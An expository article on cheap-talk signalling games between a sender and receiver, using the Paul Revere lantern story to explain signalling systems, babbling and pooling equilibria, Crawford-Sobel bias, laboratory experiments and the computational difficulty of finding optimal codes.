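# How an informed player should communicate with a partner who shares its payoff

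## The basic model: one player knows, the other acts

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same payoff in every outcome. Communication helps when one player knows a fact that another needs in order to act well. For example, a lookout may see rocks that the helmsman cannot. Neither has any reason to mislead the other, but they can still fail. The lookout may have too few signals for everything there is to see, the wind may drown out part of a shout, or the helmsman may take a raised left arm to mean "steer left" when the lookout meant "rocks on the left". Philosophers have studied these games to explain how words come to have meanings, and economists have used them to work out how the members of an organisation should share what they know. Computer scientists use them to describe a machine assistant that must find out what its user wants.

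The usual example comes from the American Revolution. In April 1775 British troops were about to leave Boston, either by land or by boat across the river. Paul Revere later described the signal he had arranged with friends in Charlestown, on the far bank: two lanterns in the steeple of the North Church if the troops went by water, one if they went by land. Boston 1775's *How the Signal Lanterns Started to Glow in American Culture* (2018) reprints his account. The philosopher David Lewis used the story in *Convention* (1969), the book that introduced signalling games, but in his version Revere reads the signal, whereas the real Revere helped to send it.

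Lewis wanted to solve a puzzle about language. People can hardly have agreed on the meanings of their first words, since they would have needed words to reach the agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives versions of this argument from Bertrand Russell and W. V. Quine, and presents Lewis's theory as an attempt to explain convention without any agreement, open or tacit.

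### States, messages, actions and codes

In the simplest version of the story, a sexton sees whether the troops leave by water or by land, and a militia captain sees only the steeple. The captain must prepare for one route. If he prepares for the right one, both men get a payoff of 1; otherwise both get 0. Suppose that, before either man looks, both think water has probability 0.6 and land 0.4.

The *state* is the fact that matters for the payoff and that at least one player cannot observe. Here it is the route. The sexton is the *sender*, the player who observes the state, and the captain is the *receiver*, the player who must act without observing it. The *prior* is the belief both players hold at the start, here the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The *messages* are one lantern and two lanterns, and the *actions* are preparing for land and preparing for water. A *strategy* is a complete rule.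 The sender's strategy gives a message for every state, and the receiver's gives an action for every message, including messages the receiver never expects to see. The two strategies together form a *code*.

Either rule may involve chance. Write σ(m|s) for the probability that the sender sends message m in state s, ρ(a|m) for the probability that the receiver takes action a on seeing m, μ(s) for the prior and u(a, s) for the common payoff. The expected payoff of the code is then

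U(σ, ρ) = Σ μ(s) · σ(m|s) · ρ(a|m) · u(a, s),

where the sum runs over all states, messages and actions. This is the set-up that Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, use for senders and receivers in general, except that they give each player a payoff function of their own. With a common payoff the two functions are identical and one number, U, measures how well the code serves both.

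A rule is a *best response* if it maximises a player's expected payoff given the other player's rule. A code is an *equilibrium* if each of its two rules is a best response to the other. The *optimal joint policy* is the code with the highest U. Equilibrium is a much weaker condition than optimality, because it requires only that neither player can gain by changing their own rule alone. The optimal joint policy must also do at least as well as every code the players could reach by changing both rules at once.

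### Cheap talk and costly signals

Hanging a lantern takes almost no effort and obliges nobody to do anything. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, calls such communication cheap talk and describes it as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable". In the formal version in Wolitzky (2024), *Lecture 4*, the message does not enter the payoff, so u in the formula above depends on the action and the state but not on m.

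A costly signal does enter the payoff. In the best-known economic examples, the cost makes the message believable. An employer who could not trust a worker's bare claim of ability can trust a degree that a less able worker would find too expensive to get. Players who share a payoff don't need cost for this purpose. The captain has no motive to suspect the sexton, so if lanterns were expensive, the expense would only reduce the payoff they share.

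In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject two opposite views that economists have sometimes held, that talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and that it is never credible because it doesn't directly affect payoffs. Credibility is a problem when the players' interests only partly overlap, as in Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model. When the players share a payoff, that problem disappears, but talk still doesn't guarantee an efficient outcome, as a full list of the lantern game's equilibria shows.

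### Two states: signalling systems and babbling

*Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) gives the general form of the Lewis signalling game. Nature picks one of N states, the sender picks one of N signals, and the receiver picks one of N acts. Each state has one correct act, which pays both players 1, and every other act pays both 0. The signals have no meaning at the outset. The lantern game is the case N = 2.

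If neither player randomizes, the sexton and the captain each have four possible rules, which makes sixteen codes. The table gives the expected payoff of each code when water has probability 0.6.

| Sexton's rule | Captain: one → land, two → water | Captain: one → water, two → land | Captain: always land | Captain: always water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land → one, water → two | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
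| Land → two, water → one | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Always one | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Always two | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The sexton chooses the row and the captain chooses the column, so a code is an equilibrium exactly when no cell in its row or column has a higher payoff. Four cells meet this condition.

Two of them are worth 1. In one, a single lantern means land and a pair means water; in the other, the meanings are reversed. Lewis called equilibria like these *signalling systems*, in which every state gets its own message and the right action follows. The payoffs don't favour either system, and in that sense the meaning of a lantern is conventional. But if the sexton follows one system and the captain the other, the captain prepares for the wrong route every time and the payoff is 0, well below what he would get by ignoring the lanterns. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) compares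 the signalling game with simpler coordination games, in which two players need only match each other's behaviour, or complement it as dancing partners do. The sexton and the captain also face a coordination problem, because the way the sexton uses the lanterns must match the way the captain reads them.

The other two equilibria are worth 0.6. In both, the captain always prepares for water, and the sexton always shows the same number of lanterns, one in the first equilibrium and two in the second. *Signaling Games* (2007) defines a *babbling equilibrium* as one in which the sender's strategy does not depend on what the sender knows and the receiver's does not depend on the signal. The sexton gains nothing by varying the lanterns if the captain ignores them, and the captain can do no better than act on the prior if the lanterns don't vary with the route. The same argument works in any cheap-talk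 game, so a babbling equilibrium always exists, even when the players' interests agree perfectly.

In other equilibria, the sexton chooses his signal at random. He could toss a coin each night to decide between one lantern and two, and with the captain still preparing for water, the payoff would still be 0.6. The odds could even depend slightly on the route, with the sexton showing one lantern on, say, 60% of land nights and 50% of water nights. Water would still be the more likely route whatever the captain saw, so he would keep preparing for it, and the small amount of information in the lanterns would not raise the payoff.

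If the two routes are equally likely, always preparing for land is as good as always preparing for water. The game then has four babbling equilibria in which neither player randomizes, each worth 1/2, along with the same two signalling systems. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* notes that such uninformative equilibria matter more when the probabilities are unequal, because evolving populations then often end up in them. Part of the reason is that the better the players' first guess, the less they lose by not talking. Acting on the prior already yields 0.6 in the table, and would yield 0.95 if water had probability 0.95.

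### Three states: partial pooling

Lewis's own version of the story has a third state. As the NetLogo Models Library's *Signaling Game* retells it, the custodian of the church hangs no lantern if the British are not coming. This gives three states, three messages (no lanterns, one or two) and three actions (stand down, prepare for land, prepare for water). We assume the three states are equally likely. There are now six signalling systems, one for each way of pairing messages with states, and each is worth 1.

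With three states a new sort of failure becomes possible. The code below has the same structure as an example that Skyrms gives.

| State | Message sent | Captain's action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not coming | None | Stand down | 1 |
| By land | One lantern | Prepare for water | 0 |
| By water | One lantern | Prepare for water | 1 |

The sexton never shows two lanterns, but if he did, the captain would prepare for water. The captain acts correctly in two of the three equally likely states, so the code's expected payoff is 2/3.

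Neither man can do better by changing only his own rule. The sexton's code fails only when the troops leave by land, and no other message would help then, because the captain stands down when he sees no lantern and prepares for water when he sees one or two. The captain already responds correctly to an empty steeple. When he sees one lantern, land and water are equally likely, so preparing for either wins on half of those nights. His response to two lanterns makes no difference, because he never sees them. The two rules are therefore best responses to each other, and the code is a *partial pooling equilibrium*, in which some states share a message although a spare message exists.

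The players can get out of this situation in two steps, but only the second raises their payoff. First, the sexton starts showing two lanterns for water. The captain still prepares for water, so the payoff stays at 2/3. But one lantern now means only land, so the captain can raise the payoff to 1 by preparing for land when he sees it. A sexton who looks only at his own expected payoff therefore has no reason to take the first step.

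Under partial pooling, a player can make some changes alone without lowering the payoff. Skyrms points out that signalling systems are the only *strict* equilibria of these games, meaning that any one-sided change lowers the payoff. Even so, players who adjust by trial and error may never leave partial pooling. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2018), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, prove that simple learners settle with positive probability into codes where one message covers several states while another state has more than one message.

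The receiver can always ignore the messages and take the action that is best under the prior, so every equilibrium is worth at least what that action earns. In the three-state game that action earns 1/3, which is also the value of the babbling equilibria. Partial pooling earns 2/3, and the signalling systems earn 1.

### Four facts about a shared payoff

Economists came to the same problem by studying organisations. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, drew on statistical decision theory, game theory and the theory of communication to study organisations scientifically, beginning with an especially simple kind. He and Roy Radner later developed the subject in their book *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as a number of decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions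 and may base them on different information. He places team theory midway between the theory of individual decision under uncertainty and game theory. Marschak and Radner asked which rules the members should follow, given who knows what and who controls what, whereas Lewis had asked how a code could arise without prior agreement.

The following four answers to that second question hold for any finite sets of states, messages and actions and any common payoff, not just payoffs of 1 and 0.

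The optimal joint policy is an equilibrium. Let (σ*, ρ*) be a code with the highest possible U. If the sender could gain by switching to some other rule σ′ while the receiver kept to ρ*, then U(σ′, ρ*) would exceed U(σ*, ρ*), because the payoff is common, and the original code would not have been the best. The same argument covers the receiver. The converse is false, since babbling and partial pooling are equilibria but not optimal. In team theory, a pair of rules that neither member can improve alone is called "person-by-person optimal", and Radner proved in 1962 that in certain static teams with smooth, strictly convex costs, such a pair is also the best overall. His theorem doesn't cover signalling games, because in a static team no member's decision affects what another member observes, whereas in a signalling game the receiver observes the sender's decision.

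Some optimal code uses no randomisation, because we can take any optimal code and remove the randomisation one player at a time. With the receiver's rule fixed, each message leads to some expected payoff in each state. A sender who randomises gets a weighted average of these payoffs, which cannot exceed the largest of them. So U does not fall if the sender instead picks, for each state, one message with the largest expected payoff and always sends it. With this new sender's rule fixed, U also does not fall if the receiver replaces any mixture of actions after a message with one action that has the highest expected payoff given that message. The resulting code is optimal and uses no randomisation. Randomising may be harmless, as when two messages mean the same thing and the sender picks between them at random, but the players never need it. In principle they can therefore find an optimal code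 by comparing all the codes without randomisation. The two-state lantern game has 4 × 4 = 16 of these, and the three-state game has 27 × 27 = 729.

A sender who shares the receiver's payoff gains nothing from the power to commit, which means binding oneself to a messaging rule before seeing the state so that the receiver can rely on it. Where interests differ, this power can help the sender a great deal. Kamenica and Lin use the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the truth, and a judge who convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prior probability of guilt is 0.3. Under cheap talk the judge ignores the prosecutor and always acquits. A prosecutor who can commit to a test that reports guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones secures convictions in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. With a common payoff, commitment cannot produce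 more than the highest U of any code, and the code that attains the highest U is already an equilibrium, so the sender can get that payoff without commitment. Kamenica and Lin also state in a note that neither commitment nor randomisation has value when payoffs are identical.

The comparison is with the sender's best equilibrium. This matters because a sexton and captain stuck in a babbling equilibrium would gain a lot if the sexton could announce "two lanterns will mean water" and be understood. They would gain because the captain would then know the rule. Once he knows it, the sexton has no reason to break it, so a binding promise would add nothing.

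Extra information for either player cannot lower the best attainable payoff, provided that getting it does not itself reduce the payoff. The player can ignore the information, so the two can still use whichever code was best before. For example, suppose the captain has his own view of the river and guesses the route correctly 80% of the time, whichever route it is. Without the lanterns, he can then earn 0.8 instead of 0.6. With a working signalling system, which already earns 1, his view does not change the best payoff.

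The guarantee applies only to the best result the players could achieve, and they may do worse. If the sexton also learns how many soldiers have left, and starts using the second lantern to signal a large force while the captain still takes it to mean that the soldiers are coming by water, the payoff falls. Economists have found that if players' interests differ, even the best outcome can get worse when one of them learns more.

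### When messages are free and plentiful

In the easiest case, where messages are free and plentiful, these results imply that the sender should reveal everything relevant. No code can earn more than the average, under the prior, of the highest payoff available in each state. If there are at least as many messages as states, the sender can give each state its own message, and the receiver can act as though he saw the state himself. This code attains the bound, so it is optimal. It is also an equilibrium and requires neither randomization nor commitment.

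The difference between two states is irrelevant if the same action is best in both, and the sender can then use one message for both without loss. If the troops could use any of ten landing places but the captain had only two ways to prepare, two messages would be enough. The players never need more messages than the number of states or the number of actions, whichever is smaller. Reporting irrelevant details does no harm as long as reporting is free and the receiver knows how to interpret the report.

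In real problems, one or more of these conditions fails. There may be fewer messages than the receiver has useful actions, so the sender must choose which distinctions to drop. Fog may hide one of two lanterns. Each lantern may have a drawback, such as the risk that a British patrol sees it. In these three cases the proofs about equilibrium, randomisation, commitment and extra information still hold, provided that the drawback is subtracted from the common payoff, but full revelation may be impossible or not worthwhile.

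Communication can also fail when the players don't share the meanings of their signals. Both signalling systems in the two-state game are optimal, so a sexton and captain who have never met may pick different ones. The sender may also have no separate messages and be able to inform the partner only through *consequential actions*, which change the payoff and also inform a partner who sees them. For example, the sexton could row across the river to tell the captain in person, which would make the message perfectly clear but leave nobody in Boston to watch the troops.

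## Checking that the two players want the same thing

The results so far assume that the sexton and the captain receive the same payoff. Two people rarely agree on everything, so before they design a code, they need to know whether their disagreement would change what the sender reports.

Suppose the sexton owns a house by the river and gets an extra payoff of c whenever the captain prepares for water, whichever route the troops take. The captain still cares only about preparing for the right route. If the troops go by water, the sexton wants the captain to know. If they go by land, an honest signal earns the sexton 1 and a false one earns him c. As long as c is at most 1, he has no reason to lie and the lantern code still works. If c is larger than 1, he would signal water every night, and the captain would learn to ignore him.

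### A test for truthful reporting

The same comparison works in any finite game. Let u_S(a, s) be the sender's payoff from action a in state s, and let a_R(s) be the action the receiver would choose if the state were known to be s. Assume there is only one such action in each state. Wolitzky shows that full revelation is then an equilibrium exactly when

u_S(a_R(s), s) ≥ u_S(a_R(s′), s) for every pair of states s and s′.

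In each state, the sender must like the receiver's choice after an honest report at least as much as any action a false report could lead to. The condition doesn't depend on the prior, because the sender knows the state and a receiver who believes an honest report knows it too. It also doesn't involve actions the receiver would never choose under full information, so the players' preferences over those actions can differ in any way.

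Two players pass the test if they agree on the best action in every state, even if their payoffs differ, because an honest report then gets the sender their favourite action. If there is also a message for each state, a truthful equilibrium exists, though the players may not find it.

### Agreeing on the best action when messages are few

The proviso about messages matters. Suppose the troops are equally likely to land at North, East or West, and the captain can send his men to only one of these places. Each cell in the table gives the sexton's payoff first, then the captain's.

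| Troops land at | Men go North | Men go East | Men go West |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2, 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| East | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 0 |
| West | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both men want the militia at the right place, but they always disagree about the second-best place to send it. With three messages the disagreement makes no difference, and honest reporting gives each of them a payoff of 2.

Now suppose the sexton has only two messages, one lantern or two, because the captain can't tell an unlit steeple from one hidden by fog. They might use one lantern for North and two for "East or West". On seeing two lanterns, the captain sends his men East, which earns him 1.5 on average, against 1 for West and 0.5 for North. But when the troops land at West, the sexton gets 0 if the men go East and 1 if they go North, so he shows one lantern instead. One lantern now means "North or West", and the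 captain's best reply is West. That gives the sexton a reason to misreport North, and the cycle continues.

Every code with two messages has this problem. In every equilibrium, even if both men may randomise, the captain's action does not depend on the landing place, and each man earns 1 on average. If the sexton could bind himself to the first code, he would earn 4/3 and the captain 5/3. The power to commit is worthless under a common payoff, but it is valuable here even though the players agree on the best action in every state.

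The problem disappears if the players rank all the actions the same way in every state. In each state, the captain's best code without randomisation leads to the action he likes most among those the messages can produce. The sexton likes that action most too, so he follows the code. The two may still prefer different codes, since one may care more about mistakes in a particular state.

### How payoffs change with the state

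Some disagreements block all communication. Lyu and Suen (2022), in *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, study a sender who publicly chooses how to investigate which of two states, 0 or 1, is true, privately sees the result, and can then say anything to the receiver. They define a player's *marginal incentive* for an action as the player's payoff from that action in state 1 minus the payoff in state 0.

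To see why this difference matters, suppose a fully informed sender's reports lead to action h in state 1 and action l in state 0. Honesty in state 1 requires u_S(h, 1) ≥ u_S(l, 1), and honesty in state 0 requires u_S(l, 0) ≥ u_S(h, 0). Adding the two conditions and rearranging gives

u_S(h, 1) − u_S(h, 0) ≥ u_S(l, 1) − u_S(l, 0).

So the sender's marginal incentive must be at least as large for h as for l. The same must hold for the receiver, who is willing to take h in state 1 and l in state 0. Lyu and Suen prove that no information can pass between the players if they order the actions by marginal incentive in opposite ways, even if they rank the actions identically in one of the two states.

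Aligned marginal incentives are not enough to guarantee that information passes. The sexton's river house adds c to his payoff from preparing for water in both states, so his marginal incentives equal the captain's for any c, yet he lies once c exceeds 1. Lyu and Suen give two further conditions, either of which, when marginal incentives are aligned, guarantees that some information passes for at least some priors. The first is that no action is the sender's worst in both states. The second is that no single action is at least as good for the sender, at every belief, as the action the receiver would choose at that belief. Both conditions fail when c exceeds 1, because the sexton then likes preparing for water best and preparing for land least in both states.

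It can also help if the receiver randomises, which it never does when the players share a payoff. In Lyu and Suen's example, a policy maker wants a small carbon tax whatever the climate risk. If the risk is low, his second choice is no tax and his last choice is a high one. The public wants no tax if the risk is low and a high tax if it is high. If the public always responded to a warning with a small tax, the policy maker would always warn. If it sometimes responds with a high tax, he has a reason not to warn when he knows the risk is low.

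### A constant bias

The best-known model of partial conflict represents the state as a number. Suppose the captain must decide how many men to call out, and the right number depends on the size of the British force. The sexton thinks the captain always calls slightly too few. If θ is the state and a is the action, the receiver's loss is (a − θ)² and the sender's is (a − θ − b)², so the sender's ideal action is always higher than the receiver's by the *bias* b.

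If the state can take only a few values, a small bias does no harm. Wolitzky gives an example with states 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 and a bias of b = 3/16. In state 0, the sender wants an action of 3/16. If the sender is honest, the receiver chooses 0, which is 3/16 away. If the sender claims 1/4, the receiver chooses 1/4, which is only 1/16 away, so the sender exaggerates. If b were at most 1/8, half the gap between states, exaggerating would overshoot too far and full revelation would be an equilibrium. But if b stays fixed while more and more states are added between 0 and 1, truthfulness eventually fails because the sender can claim a slightly higher state.

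Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a biased sender can communicate when the state can be any number in a range. In every equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the state lies in. The number of intervals is limited because the bias b, the gap between the two players' ideal actions, sets a minimum distance between the receiver's equilibrium actions. For any two of these actions, there is a state where the sender is indifferent between them. Both players' ideal actions in that state lie between the two, so the two actions must be at least b apart.

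When every state between 0 and 1 is equally likely, we can calculate the intervals. On hearing that the state lies in an interval, the receiver chooses its midpoint. Let the intervals meet at cut-points t₁, t₂ and so on, with t₀ = 0 and the last one equal to 1. A sender whose state is exactly t_i must be indifferent between the intervals on either side. This means that the sender's ideal action, t_i + b, must lie halfway between their midpoints:

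t_i + b = ½ · [(t_{i−1} + t_i)/2 + (t_i + t_{i+1})/2].

Rearranging gives

t_{i+1} − t_i = (t_i − t_{i−1}) + 4b,

so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. With N intervals, these additions take up 4b · (1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = 2N(N − 1)b of the scale. The first interval has a positive length only if something is left over, so an equilibrium with N intervals exists only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

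If b is 1/4 or more, even two intervals are impossible and only babbling is left. Otherwise, the receiver's expected loss is the average variance of the state within the intervals, which works out at

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is the loss from having N intervals of equal length. The second comes from the bias, which makes the lengths unequal. The sender's expected loss exceeds the receiver's by b² for every N, so both players prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals.

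When b = 1/20, three intervals require 12/20 of the scale and four would require 24/20, so three is the maximum. Their lengths are 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15, with cuts at about 0.133 and 0.467, and the receiver chooses about 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. The expected loss is about 0.016. If the sender said nothing, it would be 1/12, or about 0.083, so communication removes roughly four fifths of the loss. Three equal intervals would reduce the loss further, to 1/108, or about 0.009, but they are not an equilibrium, because a sender who sees a state between about 0.283 and 0.333 would claim it is in the middle interval.

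There are also equilibria with one or two intervals. Wolitzky reports a later argument for setting these aside, which is that a sender in the lowest possible state should not wish it could prove that state. With two intervals, the lowest message leads to an action of 0.2. A sender in state 0 wants 0.05, so it would do better by proving the state and getting 0. With three intervals, the lowest message leads to 0.067, which the sender prefers to 0.

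The next table shows the most informative equilibrium for various biases.

| Bias b | Most intervals | Receiver's expected loss | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1 | 0.0833 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.70 |
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.53 |
| 1/100 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.26 |
| 1/1000 | 22 | 0.0003 | 0.09 |

As b approaches zero, the number of intervals grows roughly like 1/√(2b) and the loss approaches b/3. At b = 0 the limit on N disappears and full revelation is an equilibrium. The best equilibrium therefore approaches full revelation as the conflict vanishes, and players whose interests nearly coincide can do nearly as well as players who share a payoff. But precision improves slowly, because the longest interval shrinks only with the square root of b. With a bias of a thousandth of the scale, the message for the highest states still covers almost a tenth of the scale.

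### What people do in experiments

In laboratory versions of these games, people reveal more than the equilibria predict. In Cai and Wang's (2006) *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, the state was an odd number from 1 to 9. The sender could name any combination of these numbers, and the receiver chose a whole number from 1 to 9. Average payoffs were very close to those in the most informative equilibrium, but senders revealed more about the state, and receivers relied more on the messages, than that equilibrium predicts.

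Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, tracked senders' eyes and found the same pattern. They estimated that receivers could have earned 16 to 21 percent more by combining the senders' messages with where the senders looked.

Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated that experiment, without the eye-tracking, with 118 students in Taiwan. The state s, the message and the action a were each a whole number from 1 to 5. The receiver earned 110 − 20|s − a|^1.4 and the sender earned 110 − 20|s + b − a|^1.4, where b was a bias of 0, 1 or 2 that both players knew. When the bias was 0, both players earned the same payoff. Senders then misreported the state in only 8 of 245 rounds, and receivers departed from the message in only 4. In a simpler game with three states, no sender lied when the bias was 0, and receivers departed from the message in 2 of 542 rounds. The task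 was easy, though, because the messages were numbers with an obvious meaning.

When the bias was positive, most senders exaggerated, but by less than in equilibrium. When babbling is the only equilibrium, receivers should ignore the message and choose 3, the average state, but those who saw a message of 5 chose 3.4 on average.

Hsieh and Wang explain this with a model of limited reasoning. A level-0 sender tells the truth, a level-1 sender expects to be believed and adds the bias, and a level-2 sender expects the receiver to discount the message and exaggerates further. They classified 12 to 14 percent of senders as level 0 in both games. Level-1 senders made up 39 percent in the five-state game and 25 percent in the three-state game, where more senders reached level 2 and behaviour was closer to equilibrium. On this account, some of the extra information comes from senders who haven't yet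 worked out how to exploit their position, so it is risky for a designer to count on it.

Another possibility is that the laboratory causes overcommunication. A subject who must pick a number cannot easily send a vague message such as "somewhere in the upper half". *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) tested this with 74 subjects and 1,110 rounds of play. The sender saw a target between −100 and 100, and the receiver chose an action on the same scale. Each player lost a point for every unit between the action and their own ideal, and the sender's ideal was 40 or 80 units above the receiver's. Some senders chose a number on a slider, while others typed whatever they liked.

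Free text did not bring behaviour closer to equilibrium. The correlation between target and action was 0.64 with text and 0.47 with numbers. The average gap between them was 39.0 with text and 43.6 with numbers, while the most informative equilibria would produce a gap of about 46. In both conditions, actions were closer to the target when the bias was 40 than when it was 80, as Crawford and Sobel's model predicts. However, every subject played with the larger bias first, so practice may explain part of that difference.

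### Reducing the harm from a small conflict

With b = 1/20, the sender loses about 0.018 in the three-interval equilibrium but would lose only b² = 0.0025 if the receiver learned the exact state. Both players would therefore gain if the sender could commit to honesty. If the sender cannot, the receiver could promise to let the sender choose the action. The receiver would then lose 0.0025 instead of 0.016, and for every b below 1/4 would do better than in the best equilibrium of free talk. But the promise must be binding, because a receiver who sees the sender's choice can work out the state from it and will then want to lower the action by b.

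The sender could also observe the state less precisely. If the sender can see only which of ten equal bands the state lies in, the midpoints are 0.1 apart, and a sender with a bias of 0.05 gains nothing by claiming the next band up. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, and the receiver's loss falls to 1/1200 (about 0.0008), a twentieth of the loss with a fully informed sender. Lyu and Suen likewise find that learning more can reduce a sender's equilibrium payoff, because it can make misreporting more tempting.

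Sometimes the players can talk about a question on which they agree. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who cares only about making a sale, and a buyer who wants at most one. The buyer's value for each good, and for buying nothing, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The buyer has no reason to believe praise of both goods, but the seller can credibly say which is better because it gains equally from selling either. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also benefits the buyer.

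Payments can change the incentives directly, if the players can verify the state afterwards. In the example with bias b, suppose the sender promises to pay a third party 2b for each unit by which the action exceeds the state. When a is above θ, the sender's total loss becomes

(a − θ − b)² + 2b(a − θ) = (a − θ)² + b²,

which is smallest at a = θ. An action below θ suits the sender even less, so the sender now wants exactly what the receiver wants. Honesty is an equilibrium, and the sender never has to pay. The money must not go to the receiver, who would then have a reason to choose too high an action.

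*Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) studies such promises in general. Before the state is known, one or both players commit to payments that depend on the state and the action. A payment may go to an outsider or to the other player, as with a shopkeeper's guarantee or a customer's tip. If the receiver commits first and the sender then responds, some equilibrium always achieves the highest possible total payoff. If the sender commits first, or both commit at once, there may be no such equilibrium.

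The ability to make these promises can also lower the players' total payoff. In one of Geffner's examples there are two equally likely states, L and R. Action 0 pays the sender 4 in both states and pays the receiver 4 in L and 0 in R. Action 1 pays the sender 0 in both states and pays the receiver 0 in L and 2 in R. Without payments, the receiver takes action 0 in every equilibrium, and the players' payoffs add up to 6 on average. When both players commit at the same time, in one equilibrium each promises to pay an outsider a large sum if the receiver takes action 0 in R. The receiver then takes action 1 in R, nobody pays anything, and the average total falls to 5. When the receiver commits first, the average total is still 6 in the best equilibrium but only 2 in the worst.

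## Choosing what to say when messages are few

Suppose the sexton and the captain again share a payoff, but the British could land in many places and the sexton has only a few signals. Some landing places must then share a signal, and the two men have to choose which ones before the troops move.

### Which states can share a message at no cost

When messages are plentiful, states with the same best action can share a message without loss. When there are too few messages for every best action to have its own, this sharing can lower the payoff, because the captain must sometimes take a second-best action, and states with the same best action may have different second-best actions. Suppose the troops are equally likely to land at North, Upper Middle, Lower Middle or South, and the captain can send his men North, to the Centre or South. The Centre is best for both middle landings and gives a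 payoff of 1. Men sent North can still reach Upper Middle in time for a payoff of 0.9, and men sent South can do the same for Lower Middle. For a landing at North or South, the payoff is 1 if the men are there. Every other combination gives 0.

With two messages, the best code uses one for the upper two landings and the other for the lower two. The captain then never sends anyone to the Centre, and the expected payoff is 0.95. If the sexton instead uses one message for both middle landings, because the Centre is the best choice for each, the expected payoff is at most 0.75.

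Merging two states is safe if the ranking of all the captain's actions is the same in both. Whatever actions the messages lead to, the same one is then best in both states. Lipman (2025) proves in *Why is Language Vague?* that some optimal code therefore gives both states the same message. The players can treat the two as a single state whose probability is the sum of the two probabilities and whose payoffs are the averages of the original payoffs, weighted by probability.

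### Improving a code one side at a time

After this merging, the players can improve any code by alternating two steps. They begin by attaching some action a_m to each message m. In the first step, the sexton goes through the states and assigns each one to the message whose action pays most in that state. In the second, the captain goes through the messages. If S_m is the set of states now assigned to message m, he replaces a_m with the action a that maximises

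Σ μ(s) · u(a, s), summed over the states s in S_m.

They repeat the two steps until nothing changes.

Neither step can lower the expected payoff. That payoff is a sum with one term for each state, and the sexton's step replaces each term with one at least as large. The same terms can be grouped by message, and the captain's step makes each group's total as large as possible. If the players make only changes that strictly raise the payoff, they never return to an earlier code, and since there are finitely many codes that don't use randomisation, the procedure must end.

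When the procedure ends, neither man can gain by changing his own rule, so the code is an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. For example, neither step would change the partial pooling code in the three-state lantern game, which is worth 2/3. Sometimes the procedure leaves a message unassigned to any state. The captain can then assign that message the best action for the state with the largest current loss, and the sexton will use it in the next round.

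### When the rarest state matters most

Suppose there are four states and two messages. Each state has one matching action, and every other action pays 0.

| State | Probability | Payoff of the matching action | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 |

With two messages, the captain can prepare for only two states, and the expected payoff is the sum of probability times payoff for those two states. With full information, it would be 1.9. Preparing for the two most common states, A and B, yields only 0.7, less than the 1.0 the captain would get by ignoring the sexton and always preparing for D. Under the best code, the captain prepares for D, the rarest state, and A, the most common, which yields 1.4.

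The alternating procedure can miss this code. Suppose it starts with A's action on the first message and B's on the second. Both messages yield 0 in state D, so the sexton can assign D to either. If he puts it with B, the captain switches the second message to D's action, and the code earns 1.4. If he puts it with A, the captain switches the first message to D's action, and the procedure stops at 1.3. State A now earns nothing under either message, so the sexton has no reason to move it. As with partial pooling, the players need a first step that gains them nothing. If the sexton moved A to the second message, the captain would change that message's action from B's to A's, and the payoff would rise to 1.4.

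When only the action that matches the state yields a payoff, the players don't need the procedure. They can rank the states by probability times payoff and assign one message to each, starting from the top, until the messages run out. In general, they must choose a set of actions, one for each message. The value of a set is the highest payoff available within it in each state, averaged over the states. With 50 actions and 10 messages, there are about 10 billion such sets.

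One remedy is to run the procedure from many starting points and keep the best result. Another is to add actions one at a time, always choosing the one that raises the payoff most. If no payoff is negative, this guarantees at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of the best possible payoff. In the example with four landing places, this second method picks the Centre first and reaches a payoff of 0.75, while the best possible is 0.95.

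### How hard it is to find the best pair of rules

Chu and Halpern (2001), in *On the NP-completeness of finding an optimal strategy in games*, show that a fast method for finding the best strategies in every common-payoff game is unlikely to exist. In their games, chance picks a state, each of two players observes something about it, and each makes one move without seeing the other's. They prove that deciding whether some pair of strategies earns at least a given amount is NP-complete. No known method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in a time that grows only moderately with the instance's size, and such a method for one NP-complete problem could be adapted to all the others.

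The proof turns a standard logical puzzle into a game. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each with three conditions, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". A solution sets every variable to true or false so that at least one condition in each clause holds. In the game, chance picks a clause and one of its three conditions. The first player sees only the variable in that condition and answers "true" or "false". The second player sees only the clause and picks one of its conditions. Both players get 3 if the second player picks the same condition as chance and the first player's answer makes it hold. Otherwise, both get 0.

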